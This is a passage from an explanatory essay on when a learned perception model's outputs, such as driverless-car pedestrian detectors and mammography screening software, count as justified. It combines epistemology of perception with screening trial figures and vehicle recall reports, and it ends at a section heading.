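# When should a learned perception model's outputs count as justified in safety-critical use?

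## Perception models and what it means to be justified in relying on one

A perception model is a computer program that turns sensor data into a report about what is there. The data may come from a camera, an X-ray machine or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and the report may be "no person ahead" or "no sign of cancer". A training procedure derives the program's rules from examples, instead of programmers writing them. Driverless taxis already depend on such models, and breast-screening programmes are trying them out. In both uses a wrong report can kill somebody, so the people in charge have to decide when to believe one. Philosophers have long asked the same question about eyesight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* describes the central problem of its subject as how perception could give us knowledge or justified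 belief about things outside ourselves.

### How a perception model works

Most current perception models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Training requires a collection of images for which somebody has already written down the right answer, called the label. The computer runs an image through the network, compares the result with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the result less wrong. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. Engineers then test the network on images that were not used in training, because a network can score well on its training images by memorising them. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a model that generalises to unseen examples "from the same distribution", which means images of the same kinds in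 the same proportions. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of planning with incomplete information.) Training offers no such assurance about images of other kinds.

A perception model's output depends on its task. A classifier returns one number for each class on its list, such as "red", "amber" and "green" for a traffic light. Its last step, the softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The class with the highest number is the answer. A detector also returns locations, usually as boxes around parts of the image, each with its own class and score.

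Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), also returns marked regions. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, ran it on the scans of 15,356 women in the German screening programme. The maker had trained that version on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with biopsy-confirmed cancers. The program scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and the whole examination from 1 to 10. If any region scores 60 or above, the examination scores 10.

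The softmax calculation does not justify reading a score of 0.94 as a 94% chance of being right. It converts raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 into roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Doubling the raw scores raises the top number to 0.997, but the predicted class stays the same. A traffic-light classifier will also return three numbers that add up to 1 for a photograph of a sofa. Schäfers and colleagues note that confidence scores often fail to match the real chance of a correct answer, and they apply a correction after training, known as calibration.

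Transpara's score from 1 to 10 is further still from a probability. *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis* (Dahlblom, Tingberg and colleagues, 2023) explains that the scale puts roughly a tenth of ordinary screening examinations at each value, so a 10 means "among the most suspicious tenth or so". In the German study, 1,223 examinations scored 10, and the program had found a cancer in 102 of them, about one in twelve. What a score means also depends on which women are examined. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, a study of women whom radiologists had already sent for biopsy, found cancer in up to 40% of cases with scores above 75 and in 4.5% of those below 43. Even the low-scoring women in that group were about six times as likely to have cancer as the average woman in the German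 study.

A perception model can miss something that is there or raise a false alarm by flagging something that isn't. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. In the German study, Transpara flagged 102 of the 115 known cancers, a sensitivity of 88.7%, and the study's counts give a specificity of about 93%. Moving the cut-off usually raises one measure and lowers the other. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that a modified rule, which included certain scans scored 9 and excluded some scored 10, would have caught at least 107 cancers but increased the number of scans to discuss from 1,223 to 1,759.

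Measured sensitivity also depends on how thoroughly researchers look for missed cancers. The German figure counts only cancers that a radiologist or the program found at the time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months and also counted cancers that surfaced later. Google's mammography model had a sensitivity of 54.1% in that study. The two studies used different programs on different women, but human readers' sensitivity drops just as steeply, from 76.5% for the average radiologist in Germany to 43.7% for the first reader in Britain, which suggests that the difference in counting explains much of the gap.

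### Four questions that get run together

One of the 13 cancers that Transpara missed was in a 65-year-old woman whose scan it scored 2 out of 10. The cancer was triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three usual drug targets. One of the two radiologists found it. If the programme had filed the scan as normal and no radiologist had looked, the cancer would have been missed on that scan.

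Was the output true? No, and that question concerns this one scan and the state of her breast.

The model is reliable if it has a good record over many scans of a given kind, and its record here is fairly good. It caught more of the known cancers than the average radiologist did, and only about one in 1,200 of the roughly 14,000 scans it scored below 10 had a known cancer. A single output can still be false when the model is reliable, or true by luck when it isn't.

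Whether someone is justified in believing the output depends on that person's evidence. A programme director who had those figures, from similar women and equipment, would have had decent grounds to believe that this woman's scan was normal, and much stronger grounds than a director who had only a sales brochure for the same model.

Whether to act on a perception model's output is a separate question from whether to believe it, and depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times worse than stopping needlessly, a one-in-500 chance that somebody is in the lane is enough reason to brake, though not to believe that anybody is there. Schäfers and colleagues build this separation into their software. The perception model supplies probabilities about things such as the colour of a traffic light, and a separate planner combines them with other information,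 such as the sound of a siren, to choose an action.

Philosophers use "justified" in more than one sense. In one, whether a belief is justified depends on the evidence a person has. In another, associated with the theory called reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is in fact reliable, whether or not anyone can show it. Belief in the outputs of a good but untested model can therefore be justified in the second sense but not in the first. The first sense suits a person with a decision to make, who has evidence but can't directly observe the model's true error rate. From here on, a justified output is one that is reasonable to believe and act on given the evidence, even if it turns out to be false.

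A model's output can also be true by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a well-known case in which Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts, happens to look at one of the few real barns, and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true and reasonable, yet most philosophers hesitate to call it knowledge. In a similar case from the German study, one woman's scan scored 10 because of a finding in her right breast, but her cancer was in the left. Lehnen and colleagues counted this as a miss, which seems right because the alarm was correct only by coincidence.

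### How new information removes justification

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Kelp illustrates the two main kinds in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. For example, you have tickets for a concert tonight and have checked the date, but then you get a message that a band member is ill and the concert is off. An undercutting defeater removes or weakens your grounds for the belief without being evidence that it is false. For example, a surface looks red to you, but then somebody tells you that a red light is shining on it. The surface may still be red, but it would look red to you even if it were white, so you can't tell whether it is red by looking.

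Both kinds turn up with perception models. A biopsy that finds cancer in a woman whose scan the model cleared shows that the output was false. Smoke across a street is an example of the other kind. It means that a camera-based report of "no person ahead" might have been the same with somebody standing in the lane, though it doesn't show that anyone is there. In July 2026 Zoox, an American driverless-taxi company, recalled software on 105 vehicles because, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke near emergency scenes.

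The recalled software could also fail to detect the smoke itself. Smoke that should have lowered everyone's trust was then present in the street, but nothing in the car registered it. It is disputed whether unregistered facts like this can remove justification. Kelp thinks they can, but concedes that the stock examples, such as contrary evidence in an unopened letter on your desk, are not very convincing.

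### The pedestrian case

A driverless taxi has a detector that checks many times a second whether a person is in the lane ahead. Planning software uses the detector's output to set the car's speed, and no human reads that output. The company that deployed the car, its passengers, and pedestrians crossing the road all rely on the output, though nobody asked the pedestrians for their consent.

Perception failures can be fatal. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the radar detected Herzberg roughly six seconds before the impact, and the lidar did soon after. But the software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. For five seconds it switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and at each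 switch it treated her as a new object. The sensors had detected her, but the software's output was wrong. Perception can also fail at walking pace or below. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes rare situations in which a Zoox taxi might pull away while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it.

A car cannot safely brake at every uncertain detection, because false alarms can also contribute to collisions. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) examined hard braking by the company's cars and concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Each involved a "vulnerable road user", the regulator's term for people such as pedestrians and cyclists. Zoox told the regulator that its software may have braked unnecessarily hard, in some cases after wrongly predicting a collision.

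### The mammogram case

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that this doubles the labour even though most scans are negative and radiologists are scarce in many regions. Letting a model clear the easy scans would reduce this work. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial with 31,301 women in which scans that the model rated low-risk counted as normal with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest with the model's help. Compared with ordinary double reading, this approach reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per thousand women instead of 6.3, but it also called 14.8% more women back for further tests.

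In the trial, two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, so they could catch the model's errors. The mammogram case is the same except that no radiologist reads a scan the model clears as normal. The screening programme and the woman both rely on that output until her next invitation, perhaps two years later.

A missed tumour has time to grow before the next screening. Cancers found between screenings are often more aggressive or advanced, and harder to treat, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* uses Norwegian records to show how many cancers could be missed. If the programme had treated the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores as negative, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers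 that radiologists found, or about one for every 9,500 examinations. The same low-scoring group included 625 of the 1,812 cancers that surfaced between screenings, but radiologists had missed those too.

A false alarm here is a healthy woman's scan that the model does not clear. Often this only takes up some reading time. Sometimes it leads to a recall, with more imaging, perhaps a biopsy, and the anxiety that Dahlblom and colleagues mention. In the German study, 424 of the women whose scans scored 10 were recalled, and the program had found no cancer in 322 of them.

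Specialists disagree on whether AI is ready for routine use in screening mammography. The Spanish trial reports that partial automation is feasible. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, supports AI as a second reader but finds that the evidence needed to let it replace the radiologist does not yet exist.

### Two answers, and the order of the decision

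That disagreement reflects a more basic question about whether a perceptual source justifies beliefs by default. Conservatism, in the philosopher Matthias Steup's sense, holds that it does, until there is evidence against its reliability. Meta-evidentialism, Steup's own view, holds that a perceptual source justifies nothing unless there is evidence that it is reliable. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a closely related view the "Metaevidential Principle".) In the mammogram case, under conservatism the programme could act on "normal" until there was evidence that the model was unreliable, while under meta-evidentialism a radiologist would have to read every scan until tests showed that the model was reliable.

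A decision-maker can work through the question in order. The first step is to choose a starting presumption about whether to trust the model, and to check whether the reasons for trusting human sight apply to a machine at all. The next is to decide whether it is enough for the model to be reliable, or whether somebody must also be able to show that it is. If somebody must, the claim needs a number and a setting, such as a maximum number of missed pedestrians per million encounters on particular streets in particular weather. The number determines how much testing is needed. Because tests describe past performance, the decision-maker must then judge whether the results will hold in use. They then set rules for accepting or refusing a single output and decide whether to permit deployment. After deployment, they withdraw trust when the model fails and decide what would restore it.

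## Choosing the starting presumption

Suppose a taxi company has just installed a new version of its pedestrian detector. Nobody has tested it, or seen it fail, on the streets where the cars will run. It reports "no person ahead". Philosophers of perception disagree about whether such a report already justifies believing that nobody is there, although most of them have argued about eyesight rather than cameras.

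### Three views of a red table

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, argues that if something looks a certain way to you, you thereby have some justification for believing that it is that way. If a table looks red to you, for example, you have some justification for believing that it is red, and you don't first need justification for believing anything else, such as that your eyes work. Pryor calls this view dogmatism. The justification is "prima facie", meaning that it is enough to go on unless contrary evidence turns up. Michael Huemer defends a broader version that covers all the ways things can seem to be so, not only perception.

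Suppose somebody now tells you that a red light is shining on the table, which is the undercutting defeater from earlier. Steup sorts the rival views by whether you keep the justification you had before hearing this. A dogmatist, as Steup defines one, thinks that the look of the table still gives you some justification, but that the news about the light stops it from being enough. A conservative thinks that the news has destroyed that justification.

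A meta-evidentialist such as Steup thinks that your eyesight can't justify a belief unless you already have evidence that your eyesight is reliable. Most adults have a lifetime of such evidence, so in daily life a meta-evidentialist and a dogmatist will rarely disagree about what to believe. The standard is still fairly strict, because all your relevant evidence, taken together, has to justify calling the source reliable, so one good result among several bad ones isn't enough.

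Carried over from experiences to a perception model's outputs, the three views give these verdicts:

| What is known about the model | Dogmatism | Conservatism (Steup's sense) | Meta-evidentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it is reliable | Its output justifies belief | Its output justifies belief | Its output justifies belief |
| No evidence either way | Its output justifies belief | Its output justifies belief | Its output justifies nothing |
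| Evidence that it is unreliable | Its output gives some justification, which the evidence can outweigh | Its output justifies nothing | Its output justifies nothing |

Conservatism and meta-evidentialism disagree only in the middle row, but safety decisions often fall there, such as when a fleet enters a new city, a hospital buys a new scanner, or an engineer updates the software. There is usually older evidence, from the last city or the last version, and people can dispute whether it still applies. The starting presumption determines how much that dispute matters. Under conservatism, a company can keep its fleet driving even if the old results don't apply, and has to stop only when there is evidence that the detector is unreliable. Under meta-evidentialism, the company has to show that the old results apply or get new ones.

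Dogmatism and conservatism disagree only in the bottom row, and there the disagreement matters less in practice. Steup considers an argument that justification never falls to zero, since even a discredited witness's word might make a claim slightly more probable. Steup rejects it because it implies that a witness you know to be lying still gives you some justification for believing the claim. For a detector, we don't need a general answer. If smoke is so thick that the detector reports "clear" whether or not somebody is there, the report carries no information, but if the smoke only makes the detector miss more people than usual, the report still carries a little. Steup suggests a similar distinction for human perception, where knowing that you are hallucinating destroys the justification, while weak evidence of hallucination only reduces it.

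Crispin Wright, whose defence of unearned trust comes up below, uses "conservatism" for nearly the opposite of what Steup means. In Wright (2007), *The Perils of Dogmatism*, which borrows the label from Pryor, a conservative thinks that an experience supports a belief only against a suitable background of other information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* gives examples of this background, such as that there is a world out there and that our senses are reliable. Huemer calls his own view "phenomenal conservatism", although it is opposed to conservatism in Wright's sense. Steup also points out that Pryor and Huemer sometimes write as if they held what he calls conservatism and not dogmatism. Readers of this literature therefore need to check which sense an author intends.

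### Why evidence might have to come first

Steup argues that it is arbitrary to be a dogmatist about sense experience but not about witnesses and gauges. If you know nothing about a gauge, its reading doesn't seem to justify anything, and Steup can't see why an experience should be different.

Pryor treats reading a gauge differently from simply seeing what is in front of you. If you see that your fuel gauge reads "E" and believe that you are out of petrol, your justification rests partly on what you know about cars and fuel gauges, even if you formed the belief instantly and without conscious reasoning. When you see a light ahead and believe that there is a light ahead, Pryor thinks that you need no such background knowledge.

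Steup and Pryor disagree about eyes, but they agree that a gauge's reading needs backing from something else. Their agreement helps in deciding about a perception model only if the model belongs with gauges rather than eyes, which needs its own argument. Nor is the agreement universal. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, notes that many philosophers, whom he calls credulists, would let you trust at least some sources whose reliability is open to question.

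Steup also describes a man named Ted, who has an experience of a trumpet sounding and believes that there is a real trumpet sound in the world outside him. Ted has no evidence that the belief is false or that his experience is unreliable. So he has no defeater, and both dogmatists and conservatives seem forced to say that his belief is justified. Steup thinks this is the wrong verdict.

The trumpet case may not move everyone, because hearing a trumpet is so ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stranger case, which it credits to Michael Bergmann. Some animals sense electric fields. Suppose you suddenly had an experience of that kind, as of a medium-sized animal about three feet behind you. It seems odd to say that you would be justified in believing the animal was there, but a dogmatist who thinks such experiences justify the beliefs of animals that have them should apparently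 say the same about yours. A dogmatist can reply to some similar cases, such as a man with sudden clairvoyant visions, by saying that they aren't really perception, but that reply is harder to make about a sense that real animals have.

Even Wright, who thinks that some trust needs no evidence, requires a track record in one such case. In *Perceptual Justification*, Wright (2024) imagines Fred, who sorts day-old chicks by sex as they pass on a belt. To most people the chicks look alike. Fred has to see them to sort them, but he has no idea how he does it, and the answer just pops into his head. Wright thinks Fred's beliefs are justified, if at all, only by his record of success. Before he had much of a record, neither he nor anyone else should have regarded them as justified. An untested detector is in much the same position as Fred was then.

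### Knowledge that comes too easily

Other arguments for requiring evidence first start from the consequences of not requiring it. Stewart Cohen tells a story about buying a red table for his son, who worries that the table in the shop might be white with a red light shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not white under a red light. Each step seems fine, yet Cohen has ruled out trick lighting without checking the lamps. Philosophers call this the problem of easy knowledge.

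A taxi company could likewise infer from the detector's report of "no person ahead" that there is no person ahead, and then conclude that the detector hasn't missed anybody. If the first inference needs no evidence about the detector, it is hard to say what is wrong with the second.

One defence of dogmatism is that the argument is bad only as an answer to somebody who already has doubts. Someone trying to settle whether the lighting is deceptive can't rely on how the table looks. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* attributes a similar diagnosis of a related argument to Martin Davies. Cohen responded by changing the story so that the son has no doubts. The son accepts that his father knows the table isn't a white table under red light, and is just curious about how he knows. "It looks red" still seems like a poor answer, which suggests that the reasoning itself is flawed, not just unpersuasive.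 *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* puts the problem in terms of priority, meaning which belief has to be justified first. On this view, Cohen needed some justification about the lighting before he could get any about the table.

The trouble is worse in Jonathan Vogel's example of a fuel gauge, because there the easy conclusion is that the source is reliable in general. As Barnett tells it, Roxanne's gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". Roxanne believes that the tank is full, notes that the gauge reads "full", and infers that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she infers that it was right again. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings out of ten, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

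Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. A broken gauge would have earned the same perfect score. An engineering team could easily make the same mistake, for example by scoring a detector on thousands of recorded scenes labeled by an earlier copy of the same detector. The two copies would agree on almost every scene, including most of those where both had missed a person.

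Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne went wrong. Barnett argues, with qualifications, that she went wrong on the first day, because a source can't justify you in believing anything until you have justification for believing that it is reliable. A credulist who thinks she was entitled to believe the gauge on day one has to find the mistake in a later step, and the later steps are hard to fault. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and can see that the gauge reads "full", it is hard to see how she could fail to be justified in believing that the gauge is right today. If she is justified about each of the ten days, she seems to be justified in believing that there were no errors. And ten correct readings out of ten look like decent evidence of reliability. Barnett shows that rejecting the first of these steps, for example, means accepting that someone can be justified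 in believing one thing but not in believing what she can see follows from it.

One reply, from William Alston, is that reasoning from a source's own record can be legitimate in principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains why: if you don't need prior justification for believing that perception is reliable, you can be justified in accepting each entry in the record, and then use the record to support the conclusion that perception is reliable. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that some fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the objection without banning this type of reasoning outright. This second reply seems more promising, because any sensible restriction would presumably require a check that could have turned out badly, and Roxanne's never could. But it doesn't help an untested detector much, because such a check needs another source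 of information about the street, and once you have that, you are collecting evidence of reliability.

### What "clear" does to the chance of a missed person

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that an experience justifies a belief only if you have independent justification for rejecting the alternatives in which the experience would be misleading. One of his three objections to dogmatism uses probability, and it applies well to the pedestrian case.

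Suppose that 1% of scenes have a person in the lane. The detector misses 10% of those people, and it raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes. (These figures are invented, and the miss rate is far worse than anyone should accept.) In 100,000 scenes, the results on average would be:

| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports "clear" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the lane | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
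| Empty lane | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Before the detector reports anything, the chance that a person is in the lane is 1%. The chance that the scene contains a person the detector misses is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.

Then the detector reports "clear", so the scene must be one of the 97,120 in the second column. A person is present in 100 of those, so the chance that somebody is in the lane has dropped from 1% to about 0.103%. But the chance that the detector has missed somebody is now also 100 in 97,120, up from 0.100% before the report.

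The increase is tiny, but its direction matters to White's argument. The report "clear" removes the 2,880 scenes in which the detector would have reported a person. None of the scenes with a missed person are among them, so those scenes make up a slightly larger share of what is left. In general, if a hypothesis H guarantees that you will get evidence E, then

P(H given E) = P(H) ÷ P(E).

Since P(E) is less than 1, the result is larger than P(H) unless P(H) is zero. Here it is 0.001 ÷ 0.9712, or about 0.103%. With a better detector, one with a miss rate of 1% instead of 10%, the chance of a missed person would still rise, from 0.0100% to about 0.0103%.

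McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, bases an argument on this kind of result. Adapted to the detector, the argument is that if you are justified in believing that nobody is in the lane, you are also justified in believing that the detector hasn't missed anybody, since the second follows from the first. But the report "clear" lowered the probability that the detector hasn't missed anybody from 99.900% to 99.897%, and evidence that makes a claim less probable can't justify you in believing it. So if you are justified in believing it now, you must have been justified before the report. The report therefore can't justify you in believing that the lane is empty unless you were already justified in believing that this wasn't a scene where the detector would miss somebody.

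McBride works through the example with a table that is equally likely to be red or white, in a shop where the light is red one time in three. When the table looks red, the probability that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the probability that it is *not* a white table under red light falls from 0.833 to 0.75.

The arithmetic itself is not paradoxical, because evidence can support a claim without supporting everything that follows from it. In McBride's example, learning that a playing card is black makes it more likely to be the ace of spades, but no more likely to be an ace. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute one of the premises or the use of probability.

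McBride thinks that the obvious premise to attack is the first, the principle that justification carries over to what you can see follows, but also that the principle is highly plausible. Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, denies that dogmatism conflicts with the standard account of how evidence should change our confidence. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, discuss a more radical way out. The crucial result holds in ordinary probability theory, but it fails in a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. Smith (2017), in *Intuitionistc probability and the bayesian objection to dogmatism*, reports their conclusion that this gives dogmatists a way to answer the objection. *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* has a different complaint, that White's version gets mixed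 up with the lottery puzzle. (That puzzle asks whether you can know that your ticket will lose just because the odds are so long.)

These replies may save dogmatism about eyesight, but they do little to justify trusting a detector. The numbers in the table are counts of scenes, and counts obey ordinary probability whatever one thinks about logic.

The calculation also shows that the reassurance depends on how often the detector misses people. In an empty street, a detector stuck on "clear" gives the same output as a working one. But after the stuck detector reports "clear", the chance that somebody is in the lane is still 1%, nearly ten times the chance with the working detector. You can't tell from the output alone which detector you have, because the output doesn't include the miss rate.

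White's argument shows that you need some prior justification for believing that the source isn't misleading you, but not that this justification has to consist of evidence. Pryor mentions philosophers who believe in a general rational presumption that our senses are working, which holds until something defeats it. If there is such a presumption, and if it covers detectors, then White's requirement can be met without evidence.

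### What there is to say for default trust

The best reason to think that something must be trusted without being checked first is that every check relies on something it doesn't test, and checking has to stop somewhere. To test the detector, the company needs people to mark the pedestrians in recorded scenes, which relies on those people's eyesight. The company could send them all to an optician, but then somebody has to read the optician's report, with eyes that might be faulty, and remember what it said.

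If every source needs evidence before it can justify anything, and all evidence comes from some source, it is hard to see how any source could justify anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a similar, traditional argument for scepticism. Its first premise is that our perceptual beliefs aren't justified unless we have a good reason to think that appearances are accurate. Its second is that we have no such reason, because any reason we could offer would itself depend on perception. It concludes that none of our perceptual beliefs are justified. Dogmatists reject the first premise. They can also say, more easily than their opponents, that a toddler who sees a dog is justified in believing that there is a dog, even though the toddler has no views on whether eyesight is reliable.

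Steup accepts the first premise but rejects the second, because he thinks our senses and memory give us evidence that our senses are reliable. This is circular, but Steup doesn't think all circular reasoning is bad. Perceptual experiences and the evidence for their reliability can support each other, and neither has to come first. He accepts that this makes meta-evidentialism in one sense a form of coherentism, the family of views on which justification can come from mutual support.

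An obvious objection is that this resembles Roxanne's case. If your eyes can help show that your eyes are reliable, why can't her gauge do the same for itself? Steup replies that witnesses and gauges can also provide worthwhile evidence of their own reliability, if they do it in the right way. A lawyer who asks the right questions can get such evidence from a witness's own answers. Similarly, we can imagine a fuel gauge with sensors that monitor every way it might fail in realistic circumstances, and a light that stays green while the gauge is working properly and turns red if it isn't. Someone who relies on that gauge has more to go on than Roxanne did.

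Barnett's example helps show what "the right way" might be. Raymond is on an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger whether he is a knight, hears "yes", and believes it. The answer is useless, since a knave would also say yes. But Raymond could have asked ten yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. A knave would get them all wrong, and a fool would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries. All the evidence would still come from the stranger, but Raymond would be checking it against something he already knew.

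The self-monitoring gauge is less convincing as a way around the need for evidence. Steup stipulates that the monitor covers every likely failure. In a real car, somebody would have to show that, and until they did, the green light would itself be untested. The same applies to the run-time monitors in real systems. A familiar objection to relying on mutual support, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a sufficiently detailed fairy tale could be perfectly coherent and still have nothing to do with reality. Similarly, a detector and a monitor that learned from the same images might agree on a street that neither handles well.

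Wright offers a different way to stop the regress in his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). Suppose you count the books on a shelf and get 26. You have taken for granted that your eyes and memory were working and that no books appeared or vanished while you counted. You didn't check any of this, and if you had, you would have taken other things for granted. Wright concludes that an inquiry with no unchecked assumptions is impossible, so it can't be what responsible people ought to aim for. He says we have an *entitlement* to some assumptions, which is a right to trust them that doesn't depend on having gathered evidence.

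You have the entitlement only if you have no sufficient reason to think the assumption is false, and if trying to justify it would lead you to further assumptions that are no more secure, and so on without end. Wright adds that the project must be worth the risk. Either you can't do without it, or it is valuable enough to you, in particular because failing would be no worse than never trying and succeeding would be better.

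"This detector reliably notices pedestrians in this city" might pass the first condition, if the software is new enough that nobody has seen it fail. It fails the second, because the company can compare the detector's reports with what several people see when they review the recordings frame by frame. That comparison assumes, for example, that the reviewers are alert and that nobody has mixed up the files, but these assumptions are far safer than the one about the detector. In the mammogram case, a programme can compare the model's outputs with biopsies and years of follow-up, which are also fallible but much more secure than an untested model. Wright says that the demand for checks becomes pointless only if you can't expect to reach safer assumptions than the ones you started with, and here you can reach them quite quickly.

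The detector also fails Wright's condition about risk. If we let a car drive on the assumption that its detector works, and we are wrong, someone may die who would have lived if the car had stayed parked.

Wright's more recent *Perceptual Justification* makes the same distinction in a way that is easier to apply, by dividing the conditions that an inquiry depends on into "lemmas" and "props". You need positive evidence for a lemma before you can trust the result, but you may take a prop for granted. In a physics experiment, one lemma is that the apparatus is up to standard, which the experimenter might support by pointing to the maker's reputation. Two props are that the makers haven't conspired to ruin school experiments and that nobody put a hallucinogen in the experimenter's coffee. Wright expects the line between the two to move with the stakes, because you need to be more careful when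 mistakes matter more. So a prop in a laboratory demonstration of a detector may well become a lemma when the same detector guides a driverless taxi.

Wright also argues that "I have no reason to doubt it" is a much weaker answer than it sounds. If someone tells you that it is 5.30, citing the clock on the tower, you might ask whether they are assuming that their eyes are working properly. They might reply that they don't need a view on that, because having no reason to doubt it is enough. Wright reasonably finds this reply absurd. The sensible answer is "well, yes, of course". A child can be justified in believing what she sees without considering whether her eyes are working. But an adult who *claims* to be justified, and who understands what the claim depends on, can't dismiss the question. The same applies to a company that tells a regulator that its cars can detect pedestrians.

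Entitlement is disputed even within epistemology. Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, examines several defences of the claim that an entitlement can make it epistemically rational to accept something, and concludes that none of them works. Trusting your eyes may be useful, but that isn't obviously a reason to think they are accurate. *On Epistemic Alchemy* objects that Wright's theory makes it too easy to turn a mere entitlement into justified belief. If a company were entitled to assume, without checking, that its detector works, then every "clear" would give it a justified belief about a street, and it would soon have millions of such beliefs.

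### Where this leaves an untested model

The case for default trust is strong when there is nothing better to check a source against, which is roughly our position with eyesight as a whole. But people can check a new perception model by labeling the scenes or having pathologists examine the tissue, and they don't have to doubt all human perception to ask whether one program works. The decision-maker should therefore start from meta-evidentialism about the model, whether or not default trust is right for eyesight. The people who run the tests can still take for granted that they are awake and can read their own notes, because they couldn't test anything without those assumptions.

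Requiring evidence first delays the benefits of untested models that are in fact good, such as saving lives and reducing radiologists' workload. But a model can run during testing while somebody else makes the decisions, as in the Spanish screening trial, where two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way. The company can then compare thousands of outputs with the truth before anybody's safety depends on them. You can't easily test your own eyesight this way, because you have to keep relying on it during the test.

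The hardest case is one in which nobody else can make the decision. Wright discusses a version in which Robinson Crusoe is starving on an island where the only food is a brightly coloured fruit that may or may not be poisonous. He should eat it, because he will live if it is edible and be no worse off than if he had starved if it isn't. A region with no radiologists faces a similar choice about an untested mammogram model, except that a false "normal" can do harm that having no scan would not. A woman who is told her scan was clear may wait longer before seeing a doctor about a lump. There may still be places where the gamble is worth taking. But a health ministry that took it would be using the model without believing it to be reliable, just as Crusoe eats the fruit without believing it to be safe, and it should tell the women so.

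## Checking whether the reasons for trusting human sight apply

A camera and a neural network do roughly the job of an eye and a brain, so a defender of default trust might argue that we may believe a detector, as we believe our eyes, until something goes wrong. Whether that follows depends on why we may believe our eyes. There are several possible reasons: we have no alternative to our senses, evolution and a lifetime of correction have shaped them, the other senses can check sight, we often notice when we are seeing badly, and two people rarely make all the same mistakes. The first reason doesn't apply to a detector, because the company can ask people to look at the scene. The others need to be examined separately, since each might hold for some models to some degree.

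### Evolution and a lifetime of correction

Burge argues in *Entitlement* that a belief formed directly from perception can be warranted even if the believer can't offer reasons for it. (Burge calls this entitlement, which differs from Wright's entitlement to background assumptions.) The belief has to come from a competence that tends to get such things right, and not by accident. Human sight is a good candidate because our ancestors needed it to find food and avoid falls, and because a baby who misjudges the distance to a cup misses it and tries again. Still, evolution selects for useful perceptions, and Burge points out that these can be inaccurate.

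Training does something similar for a model, so a trained detector's successes are no accident either. If Burge's account can cover machines at all, a good detector might satisfy it. But the account requires the detector to actually be competent, and nobody knows yet whether a new model is competent in a new city.

Training also corrects a detector's errors less than experience corrects a person's. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people learn from a lifetime of varied experience, not from a finite, controlled set of training images. A detector learns from a fixed set, and if the people who labeled it overlooked pedestrians behind parked cars, training rewards the detector for overlooking them too. A driver learns from a near miss at once, but the detector usually doesn't change until engineers retrain it.

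The evolutionary reason for trusting human sight is also weak when a radiologist reads a mammogram, because human vision did not evolve to find tumours in X-rays. Evolution may help the radiologist see a pale patch, but judging that the patch may be cancer takes training and feedback on earlier cases. The radiologist is therefore much like Fred, Wright's chick sorter, whom nobody should have believed before he had a track record.

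### Do models make human mistakes?

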